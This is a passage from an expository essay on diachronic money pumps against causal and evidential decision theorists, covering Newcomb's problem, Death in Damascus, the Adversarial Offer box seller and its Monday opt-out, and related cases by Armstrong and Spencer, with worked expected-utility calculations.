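# Diachronic money pumps against causal and evidential decision theorists

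## Background: predictors, two kinds of expected utility, and kinds of exploitation

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent chooses. Both rank acts by expected value, the average of an act's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. According to CDT, the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. According to EDT, she should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. The two theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices, but they can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The simplest way to create such a case is to add a predictor, a party whose earlier forecast of the agent's choice is right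 more often than chance and determines some of the payoffs.

Philosophers have used predictors to construct trades that causal or evidential decision theorists will accept and that leave them poorer. A diachronic money pump is a series of such trades, made at different times, that leaves the agent with less than she could have kept for free. Such constructions reuse the parts of two older puzzles, Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus.

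### Newcomb's problem and the two formulas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised the standard predictor case, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing, or left it empty if he forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

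| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let P stand for the agent's credences (her degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities), K for a state of the world that her act cannot influence, and u(A, K) for the value of doing act A in state K. The two theories then differ in one term, as Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, shows by setting their formulas side by side:

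EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Both sums are over all states. EDT weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act, while CDT weights it by the state's unconditional probability. If the act provides no evidence about the state, P(K | A) equals P(K) and the two formulas give the same expected utility.

It matters that the agent can't influence the states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying would change it. Nothing the agent does today, however, can change yesterday's forecast.

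For the arithmetic, Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supposes a predictor who is right 90% of the time. EDT's calculation is then:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent works instead with her unconditional credence p that the million is already there:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

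U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing does $1,000 better for every value of p. This is causal dominance, where one act does better than another in every state that the agent cannot influence.

The verdicts can differ even if the predictor is much less than 90% accurate. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis, a two-boxer, uses the exact threshold in a short proof: EDT favours one box when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. If the predictor is equally good at predicting both choices, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

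### Choices that undermine themselves

In Newcomb's problem, the option a CDT agent prefers stays the same while she deliberates. In other predictor cases, it can change. The best known is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978 and Armendt (2019) analyzes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book that names a city for that day, based on reliable predictions made weeks before. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, and he dies if he is in the city the book names.

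Some illustrative numbers make the difficulty plain. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, let the book be right 90% of the time, and let a be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. Going to Aleppo saves him if the book names Damascus, and staying saves him if it names Aleppo, so:

U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8a

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8a

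Suppose he leans towards staying, with a = 0.2. Aleppo then scores 0.74 and Damascus 0.26, so he has a reason to ride. But as he becomes more inclined to ride, his credence a rises, and at a = 0.8 the scores are reversed. As he becomes confident of taking either option, he gains evidence that the other would have been better. Philosophers call this decision instability.

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best by CDT's standard once the agent is sure of choosing it. Neither city is a ratifiable choice. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable. With a 90% predictor, an agent who is sure she will take both boxes values two-boxing at $101,000 and one-boxing at $100,000. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent who is sure she will one-box values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000.

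Neither city is ratifiable for the man, but he does have an equilibrium, a state of belief about his own choice that deliberation gives him no reason to leave. The equilibrium is at a = ½, where both options score 0.5. If the ride itself lowers an option's score slightly, say by 0.08, the equilibrium moves to a = 0.45, so equilibrium requires equal scores but not equal credences. Armendt holds that an agent who reaches equilibrium simply breaks the tie. The man will regret either choice, and causalists disagree about whether this regret counts against the choice's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frank Arntzenius thinks it does and James Joyce thinks it does not. Tossing a coin would help if Death cannot foresee how it lands, since a fifty-fifty mixture of the two acts is ratifiable. One can block that escape by stipulating that Death hunts down anyone who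 tosses a coin.

An EDT agent in the same position faces no instability, because her chance of survival conditional on either city is 0.1, whatever her credence about where she will go. At equilibrium the CDT agent values each act at 0.5, but once he has picked one, he will value it at 0.1. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, use a gap of this kind to construct a profitable sale of boxes.

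### Four complaints about money

Critics who object that a decision theory costs its followers money may mean any of four things.

- Earning less than others: followers of the theory come away with less, on average, than followers of a rival theory who face a problem of the same description.
- Expected loss: the agent accepts a deal that loses money on average, though she may win on a given occasion and could have walked away with nothing lost.
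- Sure loss: the agent accepts deals that between them lose money in every possible state of the world.
- Ending worse than a free alternative: the agent finishes with less than she would have had by turning the offers down, whether or not she is poorer than when she began.

A sure loss implies an expected loss on anyone's probabilities. It also implies ending up worse off than under a free alternative, provided the agent was free to decline everything. The reverse does not hold. For example, someone who receives a gift of $10 and then pays $1 for something she could have kept for free ends up $9 ahead, but $1 worse off than she could have been.

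Expected loss is open to challenge as evidence in this dispute because CDT and EDT disagree about how to compute expectations. A causalist can ask which theory's expectation shows the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this as their reason for looking for a sure loss rather than only an expected one.

Against CDT, Newcomb's problem supports only the complaint about earning less than others. Playing is free, and a two-boxer takes home at least $1,000 whatever the predictor did. The organiser can't turn the game into a loss by charging admission either. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a CDT agent may well realise that the opaque box will be empty for her, in which case she would not pay more than $1,000 to play. Against the 90% predictor she would pay at most $101,000, which is what two-boxers collect on average. The complaint about a free alternative fits the one-boxer better, at least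 by causalist standards, because she gives up $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

Earning less than others is also the easiest of the four complaints to construct a case for, because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, any theory does worse than some rival in a problem that pays people for following the rival. They also point out that whoever stages Newcomb's problem gives money away, so an agent can reasonably expect never to face it. By contrast, if CDT agents would voluntarily lose money to someone in a problem, that person has a motive to stage it.

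### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue against two-boxing on the grounds that two-boxers earn less. Lewis took his title from their taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells sets out the argument with two agents who face Newcomb's problem every month and believe each time that it is a one-off. Eva one-boxes and nearly always leaves with $1,000,000. Casey two-boxes and nearly always leaves with $1,000.

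It would beg the question against causalists to argue that one-boxing is rational because rational choice means maximising expected return and one-boxing has the higher expected return ($900,000 against $101,000). That "expected return" is V, which causalists refuse to maximise. Wells therefore recasts the argument as an inference to the best explanation. He argues that EDT's followers are richer on average than CDT's in Newcomb's problem, that the best explanation is that EDT's advice is rational there and CDT's is not, and that we should therefore accept this explanation.

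Causalists deny the second step. As Schwarz points out in *Why ain'cha rich?*, every one-boxer who got a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the typical two-boxer had a choice between nothing and $1,000. The two-boxer did as well as possible with poor options, while the one-boxer had much better options and passed up $1,000. Wells gives a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people two, the blue-eyed will be far richer, but nobody would credit their decisions for it. Replacing eye colour with a brain property that the predictor scans for gives Newcomb's problem.

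The analogy is good but not neutral. Wells notes that an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about it from her choice, so EDT too recommends two boxes in the blue-eyes case. In Newcomb's problem she does not know what the scan found, and her choice is strong evidence about it, which evidentialists think should count. Arif Ahmed, the leading defender of EDT, grants that two-boxing is best given what the boxes contain but calls this beside the point, since people who attend to it foreseeably do worse. Schwarz traces the disagreement to the question of when two people face the same choice. Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, and among them one-boxers do better. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside their control, including the contents of the box, so that two-boxers do better. Schwarz admits to having no defence of this grouping that an opponent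 would have to accept, and finds none for Ahmed's either.

Lewis had already called the matter a standoff, because causalists can consistently say that a predictor foreseeably rewards irrationality, while evidentialists can consistently deny that this ever happens. Evidentialists can deny it because EDT recommends whichever choice is the best evidence of riches. A predictor might announce that he will leave a million for whichever choice EDT condemns. But if EDT condemned one-boxing, one-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it, and the same goes for two-boxing. Lewis concludes that the announcement contradicts itself.

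Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, likewise argues that the argument leaves the debate over CDT unresolved. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, written as a dialogue, develops a newer causalist view that still links rationality to money. On this view, the symptom of rational choice is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, regardless of how much she ends up holding. None of this helps a critic persuade a convinced two-boxer. But an agent who hands over her own money when she could have walked away is harder to excuse by pointing to poor opportunities.

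### Dutch books, money pumps and foresight

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and credence 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. She spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. The book is diachronic if the bets come at different times.

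A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her with less than she could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats Dutch books as the same idea applied to credences, and opens with an academic who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate post at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap her contract for the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship again. She ends up with the contract she started with and has lost $60.

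This works only on an agent who treats each trade as if it were the last. Sophisticated choice means choosing now based on a prediction of what one will choose later, which in practice means reasoning backwards from the final offer. An academic who does this sees that if she accepted the second swap, she would also accept the third and end up with a full professorship at a loss, so she stops at the assistant post.

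But foresight does not protect her from a pump in which she pays at the start. Suppose the dean offers to let her keep the full professorship for good if she pays $20 now. If she declines, he will offer the associate post, and if she declines that, the assistant post. She would accept the last offer, since she prefers the assistant post to the professorship. Foreseeing this, she would accept the associate post when he offered it. She prefers the professorship minus $20 to the associate post, so she pays the $20. She could have kept the professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

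Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole arrangement in advance and that the exploiter not rely on information she lacks, because losing to a better-informed party need not be a sign of irrationality. This condition is especially important in cases with predictors.

These arguments also assume that the agent cannot precommit. She can form a plan that specifies what to do at every choice point, but she cannot make her later self follow it. If the academic could bind herself to refuse everything, she would keep her $20. Some philosophers conclude that paying is blameless, since the better plan was never really available to her. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given her preferences, but faults the preferences because they make the better plan unavailable. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) are more guarded in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*,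 and acknowledge that anyone who infers irrationality from exploitability has many objections to answer.

Dynamic consistency is agreement between the plan an agent would endorse at the start and the choices she makes along the way. When a predictor is involved, an agent can lack it even though her preferences are coherent. Consider the man in Damascus on the evening before his choice, when the appointment book is already complete. He treats tomorrow's choice like any other uncertain event, as evidence about what is in the book, so he expects to survive with probability 0.1 whichever city he ends up in. If he is offered a guaranteed 0.3 chance of survival in place of tomorrow's choice, he accepts. If he gets the same offer tomorrow, at equilibrium, under CDT he declines, because each city then looks worth 0.5. If he also had a free and safe option, such as walking away, he would bind himself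 to it tonight if he could.

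## A box seller who profits from causal decision theorists

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem receives less money than a one-boxer, but he loses none of his own. In the Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021, a CDT agent pays for a box that the seller expects to be worth less than its price. The agent loses money on average, and when they add one earlier offer, he is certain to lose money.

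### The Adversarial Offer

A seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, and asks $1 for each. The buyer may take one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. If she expected him to take B1, for instance, B1 is empty and B2 holds $3. If she expected him to take neither, both are full. Buyer and seller agree that her forecast is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, which means that he values a gamble at its average payoff. After subtracting the price, he faces these payoffs:

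| | Forecast: B1 | Forecast: B2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The buyer has no coin or other randomising device whose result the seller cannot foresee, which is a substantial assumption. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that in a similar problem a ban on randomising amounts to a ban on using CDT at all, and wonders whether the same is true here.

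Whichever box the buyer takes, the seller predicted that choice with probability 0.75, in which case the box is empty. Otherwise it holds $3, whether she expected him to take the other box or neither. The box he takes therefore holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it, so he loses $0.25 on average, which is the seller's profit.

An EDT buyer makes the same calculation before choosing, because she uses the probability that a box contains money given that she buys it. She values buying either box at −$0.25 and declining at $0, so she keeps her dollar.

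### Why a CDT buyer always buys

A CDT buyer reasons that the boxes are already full or empty and that buying one will not change what is in it. He therefore uses his unconditional credence that it holds money. Let p₁ be his credence that the seller forecast B1, p₂ his credence that she forecast B2, and p₀ his credence that she forecast neither. A box holds money unless she forecast that he would take it, so:

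P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below ½. He must therefore think that at least one of the boxes has a probability of ½ or more of holding $3. For that box:

U(buy) ≥ ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Suppose the buyer's credences are 0.7 that the seller forecast B1, 0.2 that she forecast B2 and 0.1 that she forecast neither. He then thinks B1 has a 0.3 probability of holding $3, so it is worth −$0.10 to him after its $1 price. B2 has a 0.8 probability of holding $3 and is worth $1.40. Declining is worth $0, so he buys B2. Different credences can change which box he prefers, but at least one box will always look worth buying, because the two boxes together always hold at least $3 and cost $2.

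It is tempting to think that the buyer must be ignoring the seller's skill, but the proof holds for any credences, including those of a buyer who takes her skill fully into account. Suppose he is sure that he will buy one of the boxes and that the seller knew this much. Let b be his credence that he will buy B1. Then B1 holds money with probability 0.25b + 0.75(1 − b), and the values of the two purchases are:

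U(B1) = $1.25 − $1.50b

U(B2) = $1.50b − $0.25

As in Death in Damascus, the option he leans towards looks worse than the other. At b = 0.8, B1 is worth $0.05 to him and B2 is worth $0.95. The equilibrium is at b = ½, where each purchase is worth $0.50. Unlike the man in Damascus, the buyer can decline both options at no cost, but he never does, because even at equilibrium both boxes look better to him than declining. He therefore buys a box whether CDT requires an agent to act on whatever credences he has or to deliberate until he reaches equilibrium.

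Once he has paid, he knows which box he took, so he agrees with the seller that it is empty with probability 0.75 and values it at $0.75. He could have predicted this change of mind before paying. But he would also have second thoughts about declining, so none of his three options is ratifiable. If he were sure that he would decline, he would think that the seller had probably foreseen it and filled both boxes, so that each box had at least a 0.75 probability of holding $3 and was worth at least $1.25 more than its price.

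### Two defences that worked in Newcomb's problem

The most familiar argument for two-boxing is that it causally dominates one-boxing, doing better whatever the predictor did. That argument doesn't support buying a box, because buying B1 does worse than declining if the seller forecast B1, and buying B2 does worse if she forecast B2. CDT recommends buying because of how it averages over states the buyer can't influence, and a philosopher could reject that averaging while still accepting causal dominance. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a cautious rule for buyers with imprecise probabilities that would drop the averaging and keep dominance.

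Two-boxers also say that they did as well as they could with poor options. This is harder to say of someone who has just bought an empty box. If the seller correctly predicted that the buyer would take B1, the buyer chose the only option that lost money. He could have made $2 by taking B2 or kept his dollar by taking neither.

A causalist can fairly reply that an EDT buyer did no better by this standard. If the seller correctly forecast that she would decline, both boxes were full, and she passed up a profit of $2. Everyone whom the seller predicts correctly gets the worst payoff in the table's column for that prediction. But for the EDT buyer, the worst payoff was leaving with the money she brought, whereas the CDT buyer loses a dollar to the seller.

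This gives the seller a reason to look for CDT buyers, whichever decision theory she accepts. To her, the buyer's choice is just an event in the world, so her expected profit from a sale is the same under CDT and EDT.

### How little accuracy the seller needs

The seller doesn't need an accuracy as high as 0.75. Suppose her forecast is right with probability ½ + e, where e is her edge over a coin toss, and she puts a prize of x dollars in each box she expects the buyer to leave. The price is still $1. For the scheme to work, x has to satisfy two conditions.

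The buyer must want to buy a box. He thinks that at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of holding the prize, so he is certain to want one if ½x > 1, that is, if x is more than $2.

The seller must also profit. The box he takes holds the prize only if she was wrong, which has a probability of ½ − e. She makes money on average if (½ − e)x < 1. Dividing by ½ − e gives the upper limit:

x < 1/(½ − e) = 2/(1 − 2e)

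So any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) works. Such a prize exists whenever e is greater than zero; when e is zero, both limits equal $2. A seller who tossed a coin to decide which box to fill would be right half the time about a buyer who is certain to buy one of the two, so her forecasts only need to be better than chance.

Suppose a seller is right 55% of the time, so her edge is 0.05 and the upper limit on the prize is 2/0.9, or about $2.22. If she sets the prize at $2.10, the CDT buyer thinks that at least one box is worth ½ × $2.10 = $1.05 or more, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying it for $1. The box he takes holds 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average, so he loses an average of 5.5 cents.

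The buyer has a 45% chance of coming out $1.10 ahead on any one sale, but this hardly matters to a seller with many customers. Over 10,000 independent sales on these terms, she could expect a profit of about $550, with a standard deviation of about $104.

The seller earns more per sale if she keeps the prize close to $2, since she then loses less when her prediction is wrong. As the prize approaches $2, her average profit on each $1 box approaches 2e dollars.

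| Accuracy | Prize must be between | Average profit per sale approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2 and $2.04 | 2 cents |
| 55% | $2 and $2.22 | 10 cents |
| 75% | $2 and $4 | 50 cents |
| 95% | $2 and $20 | 90 cents |

### Why a fee for undoing the purchase fails

So far the buyer loses only in expectation, and a sure loss would be harder for a causalist to dispute. If the seller's forecasts were perfect, the Adversarial Offer would already guarantee a loss, since the buyer would always get an empty box. It is harder to guarantee one when the seller makes mistakes.

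One way to do it is to exploit the buyer's regret. Once he has paid, he thinks his box is worth only $0.75. If the seller then offers to take the box back and return his dollar for a fee of 10 cents, he will accept, because he expects to lose 25 cents by keeping the box and is certain to lose only 10 by returning it. He then has no box and has lost 10 cents, whatever was in it.

The scheme fails if he knows about the offer in advance. He can then work out that he would return any box he bought, so buying one would lose him 10 cents. Knowing that he could undo the purchase therefore leads him to decline it, even though he still uses CDT at every step.

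The seller could keep the refund secret until after the sale, but then she would be exploiting his ignorance of the rules. Oesterheld and Conitzer insist that the buyer know all the rules from the start, as Gustafsson does for money pumps in general. So they put the extra offer before the sale.

### The Monday opt-out

In the extended version, the seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday on the original terms. On Monday, she tells the buyer she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20 immediately. She does not try to predict his answer to Monday's offer, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

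The buyer reasons backwards from Tuesday. He knows that he will be using CDT then and will expect a net gain of at least $0.50 from buying at least one of the boxes, so he will buy one. He may not know yet which one.

He then works out what Tuesday is worth to him on Monday. Suppose he thinks that the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, and sets aside the possibility that both are full. If it is in B1, the seller forecast that he would take B2. Since her forecasts are usually right, he has a 0.75 probability of taking the empty B2 and losing $1, and a 0.25 probability of taking B1 and gaining $2:

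0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25

If the $3 is in B2, the sum is the same with the boxes swapped. Refusing Monday's offer is therefore worth −$0.25 to him.

Paying is worth −$0.20 and not paying is worth −$0.25, so he pays. He loses 20 cents in every state of the world, although he could have kept it by refusing the offer on Monday and declining the boxes on Tuesday. He would have paid any fee below $0.25. The seller with 55% accuracy and a $2.10 prize could charge anything below 5.5 cents.

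On Monday the buyer treats his Tuesday choice as an uncertain event, as the man in Damascus did with his own choice the evening before. He expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, and anyone else who knew his habits would expect the same. The seller also expects this, so she would rather he refused the opt-out, which earns her only 20 cents.

He also pays the 20 cents to opt out if he uses EDT on Monday and knows that he will use CDT on Tuesday, because he expects to lose 25 cents conditional on refusing the opt-out. If he uses CDT on Monday and EDT on Tuesday, he expects to decline both boxes, which makes refusing the opt-out worth $0, so he keeps his money. The seller can sell him the opt-out because he expects to use CDT on Tuesday.

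### The change between Monday and Tuesday

On Monday the buyer values facing the boxes at −$0.25, and on Tuesday he values buying one at at least $0.50, though he learns nothing about the boxes in between. His valuation changes because CDT treats an act differently once it becomes a present option. *Frustration and Delay*, a paper about a related case, quotes James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, as writing that CDT treats acts in future decisions as "potential outcomes lying causally downstream of your current choice". On Monday the purchase is one of these outcomes, so the buyer takes into account that the box he ends up with will probably be empty. On Tuesday the purchase is an option, so he evaluates it without treating his choice of a box as evidence that the box is empty.

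A causalist might reply that CDT agents are known to change their minds in this way and that it does no harm. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but afterwards she takes both boxes. The examination explains the change, because only a commitment made before it would influence what goes into the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the box buyer has no such event to appeal to. The seller made her forecast on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over the boxes on Monday than on Tuesday.

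Oesterheld and Conitzer are more cautious about what the sure loss proves, and say that philosophers need to do more work on what follows from cases with several decisions. A version of CDT that judged whole plans would turn down the Monday offer, because refusing everything is better than paying. The one-stage offer involves only one decision, so judging whole plans would make no difference there, and the buyer would still lose 25 cents on average.

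In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends CDT by denying that it tells anyone to buy a box on Tuesday. In the version of CDT he prefers, an option must still have the highest expected utility when the agent chooses it. Buying B1 fails this test because a buyer about to take B1 thinks B2 is better, and the other two options fail for similar reasons. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday.

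If she can foresee it, he has no stable state to reach. Schwarz thinks that declining would intuitively be better than buying, but he would also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here. A buyer who expected to take a box on Tuesday, for whatever reason, would then be right to pay the 20 cents. Schwarz doubts that this would be very bad for CDT, because the payment and the purchase it prevents would not both be rational according to CDT.

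This reply meets the charge that CDT recommends a sure loss, but CDT then no longer gives the buyer any advice when the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, even though the buyer has an option that costs nothing. Schwarz's intuition that the buyer should decline is surely right, but the stability test does not support it, because a buyer about to decline has just as strong a reason to change his mind as one about to buy.

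### Who knows what is in the boxes

Another objection is to the label "Dutch book". A bookmaker, like the exploiter in a money pump, must not know more than the bettor. The box seller seems to break this rule, since she filled the boxes and knows which one is empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer by having an external predictor, rather than the seller, study the buyer and fill the boxes by the usual rule. The predictor hands the boxes over closed, and the seller never looks inside. She knows only that the predictor is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows this too.

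None of the sums change. The buyer values at least one box at $0.50 or more after subtracting the price, and whichever box he takes is worth $0.75 on average. In the extended version, he still pays 20 cents on Monday. The seller never needed to know what was in the boxes, because she offers the same terms whatever they hold.

The predictor does know something that the buyer doesn't, and a critic could say that the advantage in information has only moved to a third party. But the predictor isn't betting and tells the seller nothing. On Monday the buyer and the seller even agree on how much the buyer is likely to lose if he faces the boxes. They disagree only when he chooses a box, and they agree again as soon as he has paid.

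### Armstrong's repeated game

Other people arrived at similar constructions independently. In January 2020 Stuart Armstrong described a game he called the "predictors exist" problem. A player can say "zero", say "one" or leave. If a nearly perfect predictor has forecast the number she says, she loses 1 unit of utility and the game repeats. If the forecast was wrong, she gains 3 units and the game ends. She can leave at any time without further loss.

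A CDT player must think that at least one of the two numbers has a probability of ½ or more of beating the forecast. She therefore values a round, taken on its own, at ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 or more, which is better than leaving. She plays, almost certainly loses, and reasons the same way in the next round. An EDT player would leave after a few losses, once she saw how good the predictor was.

The reasoning about the two options is the same as in the Adversarial Offer, but Armstrong relies on repetition and near-perfect prediction to make the losses add up. Oesterheld and Conitzer need only one sale and a slight predictive edge, and their opt-out makes the loss certain even if the predictions are often wrong.

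Armstrong's game also depends on the player not looking ahead. Suppose she expects that losing this round will lead her to lose L more units in later ones. If she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, the round is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × (1 + L), or 1 − L/2. This is negative if L is more than 2, and she would then do better by CDT's own standard to leave. She will lose forever only if she values every round as if it were the last, like the academic who paid to swap her contract three times.

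A CDT player can notice that the predictor has correctly predicted her last hundred choices and be 99% sure that he will predict the next one, whatever it is. But CDT does not let her use this belief when she compares her options, because her choice has no influence on the forecast. So Armstrong is not quite right that she can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting her. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer also knows how accurate the seller is, and he expects to regret his purchase. He isn't deluded, although Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, blames a "causal delusion" for the losses in a version with boxes.

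In Casper's version, the predictor makes a new forecast before every round and puts −$1 in the box he expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. If each offer arrives regardless of what she did in the last round, looking ahead gives her no reason to skip the current one, so her repeated losses do not depend on short-sightedness.

### Spencer's envelope and two rooms

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, had already presented The Frustrater, the case that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider closest to theirs. An agent can take an envelope that holds $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. If a predictor expected the agent to take A, he put the $100 in B, and vice versa. If he expected the agent to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

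Whatever the agent's credences, the CDT values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more. A CDT agent therefore never takes the envelope. If the predictor is very reliable, she nearly always leaves with nothing.

She has not lost any of her own money, since the predictor paid for everything on the table. The usual complaint about money that fits her case is that she ended up worse off than under a free alternative. But this depends on how one tells the story. If the predictor gave her the $40 first and then offered to sell her either box for $40, every choice would leave her with the same amount as in the original version, but she would be spending her own money on a box that is probably empty.

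Spencer and Wells think that a rational agent takes the envelope here and both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they propose a new argument for two-boxing that does not rely on causal dominance. So one can reject CDT's advice in cases like these without becoming an evidentialist.

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, adds an earlier choice, as Oesterheld and Conitzer do. In Two Rooms, an agent who enters the first room gets $35, and one who enters the second faces The Frustrater. A CDT agent knows that in the second room she would take one of the boxes, and that it would probably be empty. With a nearly perfect predictor, the second room is worth about $0 to her. Spencer also considers a less reliable predictor, with whom the second room is worth $26. In both versions she takes the $35, although she could have got $40 in the second room.

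This repeats the Monday opt-out with a $5 fee, but here the agent ends up $35 richer than she began. Spencer does not think that being exploitable over time shows that an agent is irrational. As an example, he gives an insurance case of Ahmed's in which each choice seems reasonable but together the choices lead to a sure loss.

He relies instead on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. A decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows that some particular option in it would pay that sum, and it forces a sum if she knows that every option would. According to the principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a larger sum to one that forces a smaller sum. The argument for it is that a rational agent prefers being forced to take $40 to being forced to take $35, and adding options to the $40 can't make the decision worse for her, because she can ignore them. So she should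 prefer any decision that guarantees $40 to one that forces $35.

A CDT agent in Two Rooms has the opposite preference. Paying to opt out on Monday also violates the principle, because the fee is a certain loss of 20 cents and the agent can guarantee itself $0 on Tuesday.

One objection is that extra options can be dangerous for someone who expects to choose badly. Spencer agrees that a CDT agent is right to prefer the first room, given what she would do in the second. But the principle applies only to perfectly rational agents, who have no reason to protect themselves from their own future choices. If CDT were the correct theory, an agent who always followed it would be perfectly rational, yet she would still pay to avoid a decision. Spencer therefore concludes that her mistake is being disposed to take a box in the second room, just as Oesterheld and Conitzer trace the Monday payment to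 what the buyer will do on Tuesday.

Spencer's argument assumes the agent can foresee that she will use CDT in the second room, and a causalist could deny that she can. *Frustration and Delay* does not require this assumption. One of two boxes holds $1,000,000 and the other holds nothing. The agent can take either box now, or accept a free $1,000 now and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. A scan has already detected which box she is likely to take in the end, and the predictor has put the million in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 does not affect which box she will take or where the million is.

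Let c be the chance that a CDT agent ends up with the box that the scan pointed to. To her, accepting the money and choosing later is worth $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000, or $11,000 if c is 0.99. Taking one of the boxes immediately looks worth at least $500,000, because her credences about where the million is must add up to 1. So she turns down the free $1,000 whenever c is above 0.501. This holds whether or not she expects to use CDT in five minutes, because she can already infer from the scan how that choice is likely to turn out.

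## Whether an unpredictable buyer escapes the loss

The box seller profits only if she can predict the buyer better than chance. The Adversarial Offer therefore assumes that the buyer has no coin whose flips she cannot predict. A causalist may object that a rational agent can always find such a coin, or can simply choose unpredictably. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that the best defence of CDT would be a proof that its followers never face such sellers, but they doubt that unpredictability provides one.

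### What a fair coin earns

Suppose the buyer tosses a fair coin and buys B1 on heads and B2 on tails. The seller puts $3 in each box she expects him not to buy. If she foresees the toss but not its outcome, this rule does not determine how many boxes she fills, and his average result depends on that number.

| Boxes filled | Chance that his box holds $3 | Average result after the $1 price |
|---|---|---|
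| One | ½ | gains $0.50 |
| Both | 1 | gains $2 |
| Neither | 0 | loses $1 |

The seller fills one box if she guesses which one the buyer will buy. Guessing at random works as well as studying him for a year, because the coin toss is independent of her guess either way. She fills both boxes if she expects him to decline, or if she foresees the toss and reads her rule literally, because in either case she doesn't predict that he will buy either particular box.

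With one box filled, the seller loses 50 cents on an average sale. She would still lose money with a smaller prize. To be sure of tempting a CDT buyer, she needs a prize x of more than $2, and at any such prize a buyer who tosses a coin gains ½x − 1 dollars on average, which is more than zero. With a prize of $2.10, he gains an average of 5 cents.

An EDT buyer, who declined both boxes when she had no coin, would now toss the coin. Conditional on tossing it, she expects to gain at least 50 cents if the seller fills at least one box.

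### Why CDT never prefers the coin

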